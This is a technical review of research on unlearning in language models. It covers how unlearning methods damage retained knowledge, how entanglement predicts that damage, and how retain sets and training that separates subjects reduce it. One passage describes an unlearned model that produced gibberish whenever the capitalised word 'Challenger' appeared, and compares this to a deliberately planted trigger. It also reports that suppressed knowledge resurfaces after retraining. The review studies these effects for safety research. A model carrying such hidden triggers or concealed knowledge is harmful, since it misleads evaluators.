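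TAR's results are harder to interpret. Thorough removal might require the damage TAR causes, or the model might be hard to retrain because it is broken. Xu and colleagues found something similar with GA at a high learning rate, when brief training failed to restore even school mathematics. A method that removed the target just as durably but left the model fluent would show that TAR's damage was unnecessary.

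Recovery tests can also overstate how much knowledge a method left behind. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* found that the success of some recovery attempts depended on the answer format. These attempts may have made the model better at choosing the right letter without revealing much knowledge.

A developer therefore has to decide whether to compare methods at equal suppression or equal durable removal. A company that keeps its model's weights private may accept suppression, for which the best current methods give a low upper bound on the damage to general abilities. If it publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, so it needs the bound for durable removal, and no method in this comparison gives a low one.

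### When the replacement does the damage

Counterfactual tuning teaches the model something false in place of the target. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with methods that make the true answer less likely and methods that train the model to refuse. The targets were 200 public figures, and the retained questions covered unrelated knowledge.

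The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for six of the seven methods tested. RT (Rejection Tuning) trains the model on refusals. CFT trains it on false passages about the target. DPO-CF is a version of DPO that trains the model to produce false passages rather than its original answers, and AltPO is similar but uses several false answers to each question.

| Method | Approach | Llama-3-8B: target | Llama-3-8B: retained | Mistral-7B: target | Mistral-7B: retained |
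|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | Suppression | 46 | 13 | 54 | 24 |
| NPO | Suppression | 57 | 19 | 34 | 18 |
| RT | Refusal | 41 | 18 | 50 | 25 |
| DPO-CF | Counterfactual | 56 | 51 | 50 | 45 |
| CFT | Counterfactual | 30 | 39 | 15 | 24 |
| AltPO | Counterfactual | 64 | 39 | 52 | 37 |

Ye and colleagues divide the drop on retained questions by the drop on the target and call the result the Retain Cost. On Llama-3-8B, the Retain Cost was 0.28 for GA and 1.30 for CFT. They take this to mean that CFT does more than four times as much damage for the same amount of forgetting.

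The ratio can't establish that, because damage need not grow in proportion to forgetting. If the last few points of forgetting do the most damage, a method that stops early will have a low ratio even if it is no more precise. But some pairs of methods in the table forgot nearly equal amounts. On Llama-3-8B, NPO and DPO-CF lost 57 and 56 points on the target, but 19 and 51 on the retained questions. On Mistral-7B, RT and DPO-CF both lost 50 on the target, but 25 and 45 on the retained questions. GA forgot more than CFT on Llama-3-8B and also did less damage, so that comparison doesn't require equal forgetting. The paper's main conclusion therefore holds without the ratio.

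One possible cause is that the false passages contradict each other. For example, one might say that Stephen King was born in Beijing and another that he was born in London. When Ye and colleagues compared the gradients of pairs of passages on Llama-3-8B, nearly half of the pairs of false passages pulled the weights in conflicting directions, compared with fewer than 10% of the pairs of true ones.

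They then wrote false passages that agreed with one another and trained models with CFT on mixtures of the old and new passages. With only the old, contradictory passages, the model answered 48.8% of the target questions and 57.2% of the retained ones. With only the new passages, it answered 37.6% and 56.6%. Removing the contradictions helped the model forget but didn't reduce the damage. With NPO, the model had answered a similar share of the target questions (35.1%) but 73.1% of the retained ones, so most of CFT's extra damage must come from something other than the contradictions.

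Ye and colleagues also claim that even a few contradictory passages spoil the result, because forgetting improved only when they removed the last 10% of them. This claim is less certain, because they used one fixed random seed, and an improvement that appears in a single step could be partly chance.

Another possible cause is that training on falsehoods teaches the model to make things up. On the hallucination test HaluEval, the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that were free of hallucination fell from 71% to 66% after GA, but to between 38% and 45% after the three counterfactual methods. This resembles the target mismatch that Dolgova and Stich describe, in which wrong outputs imposed on the forget set spread to other inputs. Here the developer chose the false answers, so the damage they cause is a method artifact.

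### A precedent from model editing

Model editing, which changes individual facts in a trained model, provides a clear case where severe damage came from a mistake in the code. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats a layer's weight matrix W as a memory that turns a key k, representing a subject, into a value v, representing a fact about it. To store a new value for the subject, ROME changes the matrix to

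W_new = W + (v − Wk) · kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

where C is a fixed matrix calculated from many other keys. Multiplying W_new by k gives v, as intended.

Most edits worked, but a single edit to certain facts could break the whole model and leave it repeating one word. Someone might have concluded that those facts were so closely connected to the model's other knowledge that the model couldn't work without them.

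*Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced the collapse to an inconsistency in the code. ROME is supposed to use a key, k, averaged over several versions of the prompt, each with different random text added. In some places, the published code used the key for the plain prompt, k°, so the denominator of the weight update became kᵀC⁻¹k°. When both keys are the same, the denominator works like a squared length and is always positive. When they differ, it can be close to zero, which makes the change to the weights enormous.

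Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same cause in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. On the language model GPT-2-XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that caused collapse and 9.60 for normal ones. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, was 69 for the original model and above 26,000 after the worst edit. When they used the averaged key throughout, the highest perplexity was 71.

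Yang and colleagues also explained why only some facts caused collapse. On GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, the subject of these facts was almost always a single word at the start of the prompt. These networks represent the first token very differently from later ones, so the plain and averaged keys were far apart. The code therefore caused the damage, although the network's structure determined which facts triggered it.

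Their first repair also shows why a comparison has to match success as well as damage. The corrected code no longer broke GPT-2-XL, but only 5% of the previously destructive edits worked, compared with more than 90% of normal ones. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the test prompts, as ROME does during editing, all of these edits worked on the original wording, although only 17% carried over to paraphrases. The edits could therefore succeed, at least on the original wording, without the model collapsing.

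Gupta and colleagues then made 5,000 edits to GPT-J, one after another. With the corrected code, the model no longer collapsed suddenly, but its performance still declined gradually as the edits accumulated. The coding error doesn't explain that decline, which could come from structure that the edited facts share with other knowledge or from another weakness in ROME.

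## Evidence from the data: predicting damage and repairing it with better retain sets

A developer chooses the unlearning method, the texts a model should forget, and the retain examples meant to preserve everything else. If damage comes from what the forgotten and retained material share, comparing the two before unlearning should help predict it. If the damage is avoidable, better retain data should reduce it.

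### A score for entanglement

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Unlearning Hard and What to Do About It*, introduced an entanglement score and tested it on image classifiers. The original model represents each example i as a list of numbers φ_i, its embedding. Write μ_F and μ_R for the average embeddings of the forget set D_F and the retain set D_R, and μ for the average over both together. The score is

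ES = [ (1/|D_R|) Σ_{i in D_R} ‖φ_i − μ_R‖² + (1/|D_F|) Σ_{j in D_F} ‖φ_j − μ_F‖² ] / [ ½ (‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_F − μ‖²) ].

The top of the fraction measures how widely each set scatters around its own average, and the bottom measures how far apart the averages are. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, the two sets are equally large, and each has a variance of 1. If their averages are 4 apart, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. If the averages are 1 apart, the sets overlap heavily and the score is 2/0.25, or 8.

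Zhao and colleagues compared unlearned classifiers with retrained ones and found that unlearning generally worked less well on forget sets with higher overlap scores. This supports the idea that overlap in the network makes clean forgetting harder. But the score describes whole sets, so it may not reflect a few retained examples in the middle of the forget set, which are the ones most at risk in the linear models.

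### Forecasting damage from the texts

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tried to forecast damage to particular groups of texts in language models. They drew 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, ten from each of ten subject areas. They then unlearned each set separately from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with three methods: GA, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains a model on its own outputs after lowering the scores of the forgotten tokens.

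After each run, they measured how much perplexity had risen on the forget set, on other passages from the same subject area and on passages from the other nine areas. For every combination of model and method, the average rise was largest on the forget set and smallest in the other nine areas. For GA on Llama, they also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages. The table shows both measures, with accuracy in per cent.

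| Passages | Perplexity after ÷ before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4 | 52.1 |
| Same subject area | 3.49 | 57.9 | 54.3 |
| Other subject areas | 2.31 | 59.0 | 56.2 |

The damage spread to other subjects, with perplexity more than doubling on passages unrelated to the forget set. The drop in question accuracy varied much less by subject than the rise in perplexity did. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points in the same subject area and by 2.9 points elsewhere. Most of the extra perplexity near the target may therefore reflect lost familiarity with wording, with little further loss of facts.

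GA had no retain term in these runs, so some damage everywhere is expected from the method alone. The other two methods did less damage elsewhere, but they also had much less effect on the forget set, raising perplexity there by at most 65%, compared with about 400% for GA on Llama. These runs therefore don't show which method was more precise.

To make runs of different strength comparable, Su and colleagues tried to predict a ratio. For a forget set f and a test set e, it is

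ρ = log(perplexity on e after ÷ before) / log(perplexity on f after ÷ before).

A ratio of 0 means the test set was undamaged, and a ratio of 1 means it was damaged as much as the forget set. The ratio computed from the averages in the table is about 0.78 for the same subject area and 0.52 for the others.

They described each pair of sets with 80 features, such as the length of the passages, the variety of their vocabulary and the distance between the sets' average embeddings. Then they trained three kinds of regression model on nine subject areas and tested them on the tenth. The best of the three explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in ρ, depending on the language model and the unlearning method. Picking the best after seeing the results makes the forecasts look somewhat better than they are. For GA on Qwen, the best regression explained 75% and the worst 26%.

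It is less clear how well the forecasts rank test sets from most to least at risk. For UNDIAL, the paper reports a rank correlation of at least 0.86 on both language models in one place and 0.59 on Llama in another, under what seems to be the same procedure. A correlation of 0.86 or more would make the forecast a reliable guide to which runs to avoid, while 0.59 would make it useful mainly for deciding what to check first.

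The distance between the two sets' average embeddings was the strongest single predictor, with more damage when the sets were closer. These embeddings came from a separate, small model that turns sentences into vectors, and none of the 80 features measures anything inside the language model being unlearned. The forecasts therefore show that damage increases with similarity between texts, which can arise because the texts share vocabulary, one subject depends on the other, or a network has stored them together.

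Comparing language models would give more direct evidence about entanglement in a particular network. Su and colleagues used the same 100 forget sets on Llama and Qwen. If the same method damaged the two models in different places, the texts couldn't explain the difference, and one could check whether each model's internal distances did.

### Private records and shared gradients

Chen and colleagues unlearned some of the private details in the Enron emails and measured how much less likely the model became to produce the others. They then tested three possible explanations for which other details it forgot: links between people who had emailed each other, similarity between the model's internal representations, and similarity between gradients.

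The email links did not predict forgetting (a correlation of −0.04). Similar representations predicted it weakly (0.36), and similar gradients predicted it well (0.73). So when a model forgets one employee's phone number, the records of people that employee wrote to are no more likely to be damaged than anyone else's. A developer who protected a person's known contacts would probably be protecting the wrong records.

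The success of gradients is less surprising than it looks. The measure is the dot product of two records' gradients,

A(i, j) = ∇L(x_i) · ∇L(x_j),

where L is the model's loss on the private detail. A small step of gradient ascent on record j, with step size η, raises the loss on record i by about η · A(i, j). This follows from calculus and holds for any differentiable model. The dot product plays the part that the overlap between two examples plays in linear regression. What the correlation adds is evidence that a measurement from before unlearning remains informative after many steps.

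A dot product also grows with the length of each gradient, so a record whose loss is very sensitive to the weights can get a high score with many others even if it shares little with them. The similarity between representations is a cosine, which ignores length, and this difference may explain part of the gap between 0.73 and 0.36. Using the cosine between gradients instead would show how much of the prediction comes from their direction, which is closer to what entanglement means.

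Shared wording could also produce similar gradients. Two email addresses at the same company end in the same tokens, so an unlearning step that makes that ending less likely in one address also makes it less likely in the other. That would be entanglement in the broad sense of shared structure, but a developer could probably avoid much of the damage by training only on the part that identifies the person.

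The researchers wanted to remove all of these details, so the experiment doesn't show how large the dot products with knowledge worth keeping are.

### A correlation that changes sign

In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2026) also studied targeted facts, and asked which of them a model could still recall after unlearning. They used a graph of names to measure entanglement. For the Harry Potter books, the graph links characters, places and objects that appear in the same chapters. For US senators who served between 2000 and 2010, it links names that appear in the same Wikipedia articles.

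Their main score belongs to a prompt. It adds up the names in the prompt and gives less weight to those further from the most prominent names in the graph:

score(x) = Σ_n freq(n) · 0.85^hops(n),

where freq(n) is how often the prompt mentions name n and hops(n) is the number of links between n and the nearest prominent name. A prompt that mentions Harry Potter once and a character two links away once scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72.

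The experiments covered four language models, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, and two unlearning methods. Before unlearning, the models gave more factual answers to prompts with higher scores, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. WHP, named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter?*, trains a model to continue forget texts with generic replacements. GA+KL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs on retain data. After WHP, the correlation weakened but stayed positive, between 0.16 and 0.33. After GA+KL, it was negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, for all four models and both subjects.

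The correlation changes sign with the method, which suggests that entanglement does not simply make facts harder to forget. Shah and colleagues conclude that WHP hides answers but leaves the connections behind them intact, while GA+KL damages those connections. Many facts in the forget set share parameters with a highly connected fact, so gradient ascent changes those parameters repeatedly.

The two results conflict less when each is compared with the original models. In the paper's regression, the slope of recall against the score (in log-odds) is about 0.89 for the original models, 0.27 after WHP and −0.57 after GA+KL. Both methods weakened the advantage of well-connected prompts, and GA+KL reversed it. The names with the most connections are probably also mentioned most in the training data, so the original model knows them best. That would help facts about them survive unlearning, while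 shared parameters would expose those facts to more damage. The sign of the slope after unlearning depends on which effect is larger, and a single correlation can't separate the two.

The amount of forgetting also differed. GA+KL lowered recall on direct questions by 27 to 42 points and WHP by 5 to 30, and a model that has forgotten little will still resemble the original. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the sign still differed for the smallest model on the senators, where WHP lowered recall by 30 points and GA+KL by 34.

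Shah and colleagues also tried to show that entanglement was the cause by rewriting prompts to change their scores. Adding names to low-scoring prompts raised factual recall from 11% to 69% after unlearning with WHP but lowered it from 13% to 4% after unlearning with GA+KL. Removing names from high-scoring prompts lowered recall from 74% to 12% after WHP and raised it from 37% to 62% after GA+KL.

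This intervention changes several things at once. In one example, a prompt about Hermione casting a spell to protect her friends was rewritten to include the name of the spell, two friends, a place and a battle. These additions give the model far more help, but they also contain more forget-tokens, which could disrupt the model on their own. The judges were language models that were given the response but not the question or a correct answer, so a response could have scored well by repeating true details from the prompt.

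Some of the paper's other numbers don't fit a negative relationship between score and recall after GA+KL. Before any rewriting, the high-scoring prompts in this experiment had a recall of 37% and the low-scoring ones 13%, the opposite of what the correlation predicts. Prompts that appealed to authority, such as those addressing the model as a Hogwarts records official, had the highest average scores of the four phrasings. After GA+KL, their recall was 5 to 17 points higher than the plain question's in all eight combinations of model and subject. The negative correlation may hold among prompts of one style, but the score doesn't reliably predict what a model still recalls after GA+KL.

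The paper's best forecast of factual recall had an AUC of 0.834, meaning it ranked a factual answer above a non-factual one 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The forecast also used the unlearning method, the model's size, the subject and the phrasing of the prompt. It covered the original models too, so some of its accuracy could come from distinguishing them from the unlearned ones. A simpler version trained on one subject and tested on the other had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.69. Three alternative graph measures, all almost perfectly correlated with the main score, each had an AUC of about 0.51 when used alone across all the conditions.

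The 0.834 figure is therefore weak evidence that entanglement alone predicts what survives. A better test would predict each fact's drop in recall separately for each method and compare facts the original model knew equally well. To measure collateral damage, it would also have to include facts that nobody wanted to remove.

### Two training sets for one forget topic

Changing the retain set gives more direct evidence than a correlation. Peleg and colleagues did this with SUITE, a set of training and test questions in which the retain questions lie at graded distances from the target. One of its four forget topics is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The retain questions resemble the forget questions in different ways:

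- Semantic questions fall into 16 tiers. Tier 0 asks about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers move through similar spacecraft and disasters to more distant subjects.
- Syntactic questions have the form of a forget question but a different subject. One asks how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.
- Lexical questions use a word from the forget set in another sense, for example by asking how deep the Challenger Deep is.
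- General questions cover unrelated knowledge.

The test questions differ from the training questions, and the five most distant semantic tiers appear only in the test. The test's forget questions include indirect ones, which describe the disaster without naming it.

For comparison, Peleg and colleagues built a narrower training set modeled on the design of an earlier benchmark. It has only direct forget questions, which name the topic, and retain questions from tiers 1 to 5. They used both sets to unlearn the Challenger disaster from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and tested every model on SUITE.

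The table gives percentages, first for the narrower set and then for SUITE. A fact counts as recoverable if any phrasing reveals it. JensUn is an earlier version of JensUn++, and PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem.

| Method | Facts still recoverable | Retained questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 16 → 4 | 23.8 → 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 → 12 | 40.8 → 39.8 |
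| PDU | 92 → 36 | 39.5 → 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 → 100 | 46.9 → 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 → 0 | 45.7 → 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4 → 0 | 47.1 → 50.5 |

GradDiff recovered most of its lost retain score and also forgot more. NPO's retain score stayed about the same, but by this strict test it forgot 22 of the 25 facts, up from almost none. RMU kept more of the retained knowledge, but direct and indirect questions together still revealed 68% of the facts, down from 80%.

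We can't attribute all of GradDiff's gain to the data. Peleg and colleagues tuned each method separately on each training set, and the GradDiff run on SUITE used a learning rate ten times lower than the run on the narrower set. It also gave the retain loss twice the weight of the forget loss, while the other run weighted them equally. With equal weights and a learning rate five times lower than on the narrower set, GradDiff scored 39.7% on SUITE. The better data probably helped a great deal, but GradDiff wasn't run with the same settings on both sets, so we can't say how much.

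JensUn allows a fairer comparison. With the same loss weights and a slightly higher learning rate, it scored 48.8% after training on SUITE and 45.7% after training on the narrower set. Two neighbouring learning rates on SUITE gave 46.3% and 47.2%. SUITE's advantage is therefore probably between one and three points for this method, which did little damage to begin with.

### What stays lost nearest the target

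The average over all retained questions is a poor guide to performance on tier 0, which contains the facts closest to the target and most at risk. The original model answered 44% of the tier 0 questions about the shuttle. After training on the narrower set, GradDiff, RMU, JensUn and JensUn++ answered none of them, and NPO did best with 16%. Yet JensUn++ still answered 47.1% of the retained questions overall.

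Functional dependence is an unlikely cause, since a person can know when the shuttle first flew without knowing about the disaster. With the narrower set, little in the training encouraged the models to keep such facts. Every forget question named Challenger and no retain question concerned the shuttle, so a model could satisfy the training objective by refusing any question about the shuttle. JensUn++ gave its standard refusal when asked for the year of the first flight, but this is only weak evidence that it had lost the answer.

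Some models learned an even cruder rule. After training on the narrower set, the RMU model produced gibberish for all ten test questions that used "Challenger" in an unrelated sense, including one about a car. When Peleg and colleagues wrote the word in lower case, the model gave readable answers again. It had evidently kept its knowledge of cars, and the capitalised word had become a trigger like the one Dang and colleagues created with the name of a virus.

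When trained with SUITE's questions, which include tier 0, JensUn++ correctly answered 36% of the tier 0 test questions about the shuttle and revealed none of the forgotten facts. There are only 25 of these test questions, so the remaining loss is two answers, from eleven correct to nine.

The researchers then made Llama forget all four topics one after another. The other three were the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. The table shows the percentage of tier 0 questions that each model could still answer. The Salem topic has no tier 0.

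| Method | Challenger | Steve Jobs | Britney Spears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44 | 52 | 36 |
| GradDiff | 8 | 28 | 16 |
| NPO | 28 | 28 | 16 |
| PDU | 24 | 44 | 24 |
| JensUn | 16 | 36 | 24 |
| JensUn++ | 32 | 52 | 32 |

After unlearning with GradDiff, the model still answered 43% of all retained questions on the Challenger topic, but only 8% of those about the shuttle. Even with better retain data, most of the remaining damage was to knowledge close to the target.

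JensUn++ forgot every targeted fact about Jobs's illness and still scored 52% on his life and career, the same as the original model. By this test, all the loss in the other methods' tier 0 scores for Jobs was avoidable. But an equal score doesn't mean that every fact survived. The original model could name the friend who travelled to India with Jobs, while JensUn++ refused to answer. Since their scores are equal, JensUn++ presumably gained a correct answer on another question.

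Results were worse on Ministral-3-3B. When Peleg and colleagues made it forget all four topics at once, JensUn++ left none of the targeted facts recoverable. The average retain score fell by only 1.8 points, but the tier 0 score fell from 38.7% to 22.7%. The other methods scored up to 26.7% on tier 0 but left more than 60% of the targeted facts recoverable. Nobody has yet shown that thorough forgetting can spare the closest facts on this model.

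### Repaired, protected or taught again?

A retain set can raise a score either by preventing unlearning from damaging existing knowledge or by teaching the model new answers that make up for what it lost. Only in the first case does the original knowledge survive.

Some methods did teach the model new answers, but it memorised them without getting better at other questions. After all four topics were unlearned together from Llama, the NPO model correctly answered 94% of the retain questions used in its training and the PDU model 95%, compared with 44% for the original model. On the test questions, which were not used in training, they scored 50.6% and 52.4%, slightly below the original model's 53.2%.

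This matters for older benchmarks that test retention with the training questions. On the narrower set, the model unlearned with NPO answered 76.5% of the retain questions from training, compared with 27.7% for the original model. The same model lost ten points on the SUITE test questions, but a developer who looked only at the training questions would conclude that unlearning had greatly improved its knowledge of space missions.

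JensUn++ is a better test of protection because its retain loss trains the model to reproduce the original model's outputs rather than the correct answers. The trained model answered 47% of its retain training questions correctly, only slightly more than the original model, so it had learned few new facts. On the five most distant tiers of the Challenger topic, which it never saw in training, it scored 65.6%, compared with 64.8% for the original. Teaching can hardly explain that result, and the most likely explanation is that the retain questions kept the change to the model narrow and that this protection extended to questions outside the training set.

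Entanglement could still explain why those facts needed protection. The retain data may have forced the model to separate two areas it had processed together, or may only have taught it when to refuse. Either way, by the standard of forgetting that Peleg and colleagues used, the damage that occurred without those data was avoidable. The linear theory predicts that fine-tuning on retained examples protects new inputs less well the more they resemble the forget set. The losses in tier 0 fit that prediction, although misplaced refusals would also produce them.

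The protection may also depend on the target being suppressed rather than erased. Peleg and colleagues took models that had forgotten all four topics together and trained them normally on the retain questions, which contain none of the forgotten facts. The share of recoverable facts rose from 38% to 62% for GradDiff on Llama. For JensUn++, it rose from 8% to 11% on Llama and from 0% to 23% on Ministral. Since training on neighbouring facts made some forgotten facts accessible again, the models must still have contained them. SUITE therefore shows only that a model can suppress the target while keeping most of its neighbours.

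### Sampling the nearest neighbours

SUITE changed several things at once, including the forms of the forget questions, so the comparison doesn't show which data protected the retained knowledge. Peleg and colleagues also left out one kind of retain question at a time. Without the syntactic questions, JensUn++'s retain score fell from 50.5% to 48.5%. Leaving out the lexical or general questions lowered the score by at most one point. They didn't leave out tier 0 or the other close tiers, which would have been the most useful test of entanglement.

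Sampling retain examples from the target's nearest neighbours would fill this gap. An experimenter could build two retain sets of equal size, one from the neighbours and one from random subjects, and use the same unlearning method and settings with both. The experimenter should compare checkpoints that have forgotten the target equally, and test them on neighbours that are in neither set. To measure how much the model learns from the retain sets themselves, the experimenter could also train the original model on each set without unlearning.

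If retaining some neighbours protects other neighbours much better than retaining random examples does, generic damage from a crude method can't be the whole explanation. If both retain sets work equally well, there is little reason to think the neighbours needed special protection. A third retain set could share the forget set's vocabulary but not its subject. If it worked as well as the true neighbours, the problem would be shared words, and a developer could fix it without finding every related fact in advance.

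## Experiments that change how entangled the model is

Retain questions about the space shuttle protected other facts about it, but that result doesn't show how much the protection depended on how the network stored those facts. To find out, an experimenter has to change the network while keeping the forget set, retain set and method the same. Wybitul and colleagues did this with six small language models that were trained on the same text but differed in how much they separated biology from other subjects.

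### Training biology into its own parameters

To separate the subjects, they borrowed a training technique called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced as a safety measure in *Beyond Data Filtering*. A developer confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network during training, then deletes that part.

In each of the network's 16 layers, the developer reserves a small subnetwork for biology. Here it consisted of 1 of the 32 attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units. Each training example then gets one of three treatments:

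1. **Biology articles.** The whole network predicts the text, and training computes a gradient for every parameter. It then sets the gradients outside the biology subnetwork to zero, so only the subnetwork changes.
2. **A random 10% of the other articles.** Training switches the subnetwork off before the network makes its prediction. Only the remaining parameters change, and they learn to predict the text without the subnetwork's help.
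3. **The other 90%.** Training proceeds as usual and can change every parameter.

The third group matters because an article about medicine may contain a good deal of unlabelled biology. Once training on the labelled articles has made the subnetwork the main store of biology, unlabelled biology tends to end up there too, an effect known as absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled. After the subnetwork was deleted, the model was only as good at Spanish as ordinary training on 965,000 Spanish tokens would have made it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

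Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM only to make models in which biology knowledge was less entangled with other knowledge. They then ran standard unlearning methods on the complete models, without deleting the subnetwork.

### Six degrees of separation

Each model had 254 million parameters and trained on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens. The forget set was the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an adjacent set. The models trained on these articles too, but the researchers used them only for testing during unlearning. Everything else was retain data.

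The researchers trained normally at first and switched to SGTM for the last p% of the steps, with p set to 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100. They didn't scatter the SGTM steps at random, because absorption would then have separated biology strongly even at a low p.

To check that the models really differed, they took texts from two areas at a time and averaged the final layer's activations over each text. This gave two clouds of vectors, which they compared in three ways:

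- The Variance Entanglement Score is the ratio of scatter to separation that Zhao and colleagues introduced for image classifiers.
- Maximum mean discrepancy is the distance between the clouds' averages after a transformation that also brings out differences in their shape.
- The sliced 2-Wasserstein distance reflects how far one would have to move the points of one cloud to turn it into the other, averaged over 512 random directions.

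All three showed biology moving away from both the retain and the adjacent texts as p increased. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the suite contains three fairly entangled models and three better separated ones, with smaller differences within each group.

The distance between retain and adjacent texts served as a control. Because SGTM treats these two areas alike, the distance should have stayed constant. It grew instead, so the training changed more than the one relation it was meant to change, but the increase was three to four times smaller than the one between biology and retain texts. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that absorption is the cause, because adjacent articles contain unlabelled biology, which would lead SGTM to reshape their representations more.

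### The same unlearning on every model

The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to each model. One was RMU, which steers activations on forget texts towards a random target. Write CE(θ; D) for the model's average loss per token on a set of texts D. The other two methods, Weighted Gradient Ascent (WGA) and Weight Divergence Regularization (WDR), minimise

L_WGA = CE(θ; retain) − λ · CE_w(θ; forget)

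L_WDR = CE(θ; retain) − λ · √[ (1/|θ|) Σ_i (θ_i − θ_0,i)² ].

WGA is close to GradDiff, but CE_w multiplies each forget token's loss by the token's probability raised to the power 0.1. A token with a probability of 50% keeps 93% of its weight, and a token with a probability of one in ten billion keeps 10%. The push to forget a token therefore weakens slowly as its probability falls.

WDR trains on the retain set while moving the weights θ as far as possible from their original values θ_0. Its loss doesn't use the forget set. The model loses its knowledge of biology because nothing in the training preserves it.

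For each model and method, the researchers tried four to six settings with five random seeds each. They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third. The retain cost is the rise in loss on the retain texts at that point, and the adjacent cost is the rise on adjacent texts. The table compares the most entangled model (p = 0) with the best separated ones.

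| Method | Reduction in retain cost | Adjacent cost |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping errors | Same ordering, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear ordering |

Under WGA, the six models split into the same two groups as they did on the separation measures. Under RMU, the model with p = 20% did about as well as the separated group, although by all three measures it belonged with the entangled group.

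The forget set, the retain set and the method were the same for every model, so they can't explain the differences. Functional dependence can't either, because it should cause similar damage in every model that learned the material. One would most expect it to matter in the adjacent subjects, but separation cut the damage there under WGA to about a quarter of what it was in the ordinary model. Dependence therefore made at most about a quarter of the ordinary model's damage in those subjects unavoidable, provided that a rise of 0.4 removed the same biology from both models.

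The error bars cover repeated unlearning runs, not repeated training. Each value of p has only one trained network, so chance differences between networks could look like an effect of separation. If p had no effect, the three networks with the highest p would still take the top three of six places by chance one time in twenty. The three unlearning methods aren't independent tests, because they all used the same six networks. Training several networks at p = 0 and p = 100 would settle this better than adding more unlearning methods.

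RMU's result is unclear on adjacent topics, where the question matters most. Unlearning damages these topics more than the retain texts, and no retain term protects them. Wybitul and colleagues think RMU did too little damage there for them to detect an ordering, so they don't conclude that separation had no effect.

### How much the method mattered

The same results also support the other explanation, that blunt methods cause collateral damage. RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to retained knowledge as WDR, so replacing WDR with RMU reduced the damage far more than separating biology did under any method. On these figures, even the most entangled model lost much less under RMU than the best separated model lost under WDR.

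Wybitul and colleagues did not set out to rank methods, and they tried only a few settings of each. They also compared the methods at an equal rise in loss, which doesn't guarantee equally thorough removal. When Shilov and colleagues used RMU on a similar Wikipedia model, 50 steps of further training restored its biology knowledge to the level of an ordinary model. A model from which they had deleted the SGTM subnetwork needed 350 steps. RMU may therefore do little collateral damage because it suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. WDR was designed to make unlearning hard to reverse, so some of the extra damage it does may come from more durable forgetting.

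Average loss on ordinary articles could also miss some of RMU's damage. RMU models can fail when a word from the forget set appears in an unrelated question, and articles on history or geography rarely contain such words.

The results fit the view that network and method cause damage jointly, although they don't fit its simplest version. If damage were just a network factor multiplied by a method factor, separating biology would cut the cost by the same ratio under every method. Instead the ratio was about 4 for two methods and 1.3 for the third. WDR's loss may explain the exception. It pushes the weights away from their old values in any direction, so much of the damage probably comes from the size of the movement and has little to do with what biology shares with other subjects. (The overlapping errors for WDR mean that its true ratio is uncertain.)

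### Separate, or only concentrated?

SGTM makes biology share less with other knowledge and also packs it into a few parameters, which researchers call localisation. The two effects often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A few hidden units could store all of a model's virology and also help it conjugate verbs, so the virology would be localised but entangled. Virology could also be spread over every layer in directions that no other subject uses, making it separate but not localised.

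In the SGTM experiment, the two rose together. Shilov and colleagues showed how strong the localisation can be by switching off all masking in a trained model and measuring the gradients from different texts. Relative to parameter size, the gradients from Spanish texts were concentrated in the reserved subnetwork, and those from English texts in the rest. If biology behaves the same way, unlearning it with WGA would mainly change the biology subnetwork. The rest of the network has also been trained with that subnetwork switched off, as part of the second treatment. The separated models may therefore have survived unlearning well because they had already been trained to work without the parameters it damages.

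If entanglement is defined as shared parameters or pathways, this could fairly be called low entanglement, since subjects that don't need the biology parameters don't share them. But the three separation measures used only final-layer activations, so they can't show which kind of sharing mattered. RMU, for example, operates at the seventh layer.

Another experiment that stored knowledge in chosen parameters shows that localisation alone doesn't make ordinary methods precise. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented people's private details. They divided the people into six groups and allowed training on each group's details to change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups were to be forgotten and three retained, so the two sets of details went into different weights.

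Standard unlearning methods produced good-looking outputs on these models but mostly failed to target the weights that held the details, and the details resurfaced under attack. When the researchers gave a simple gradient-based method the location of the details, it erased them thoroughly and made them much harder to recover.

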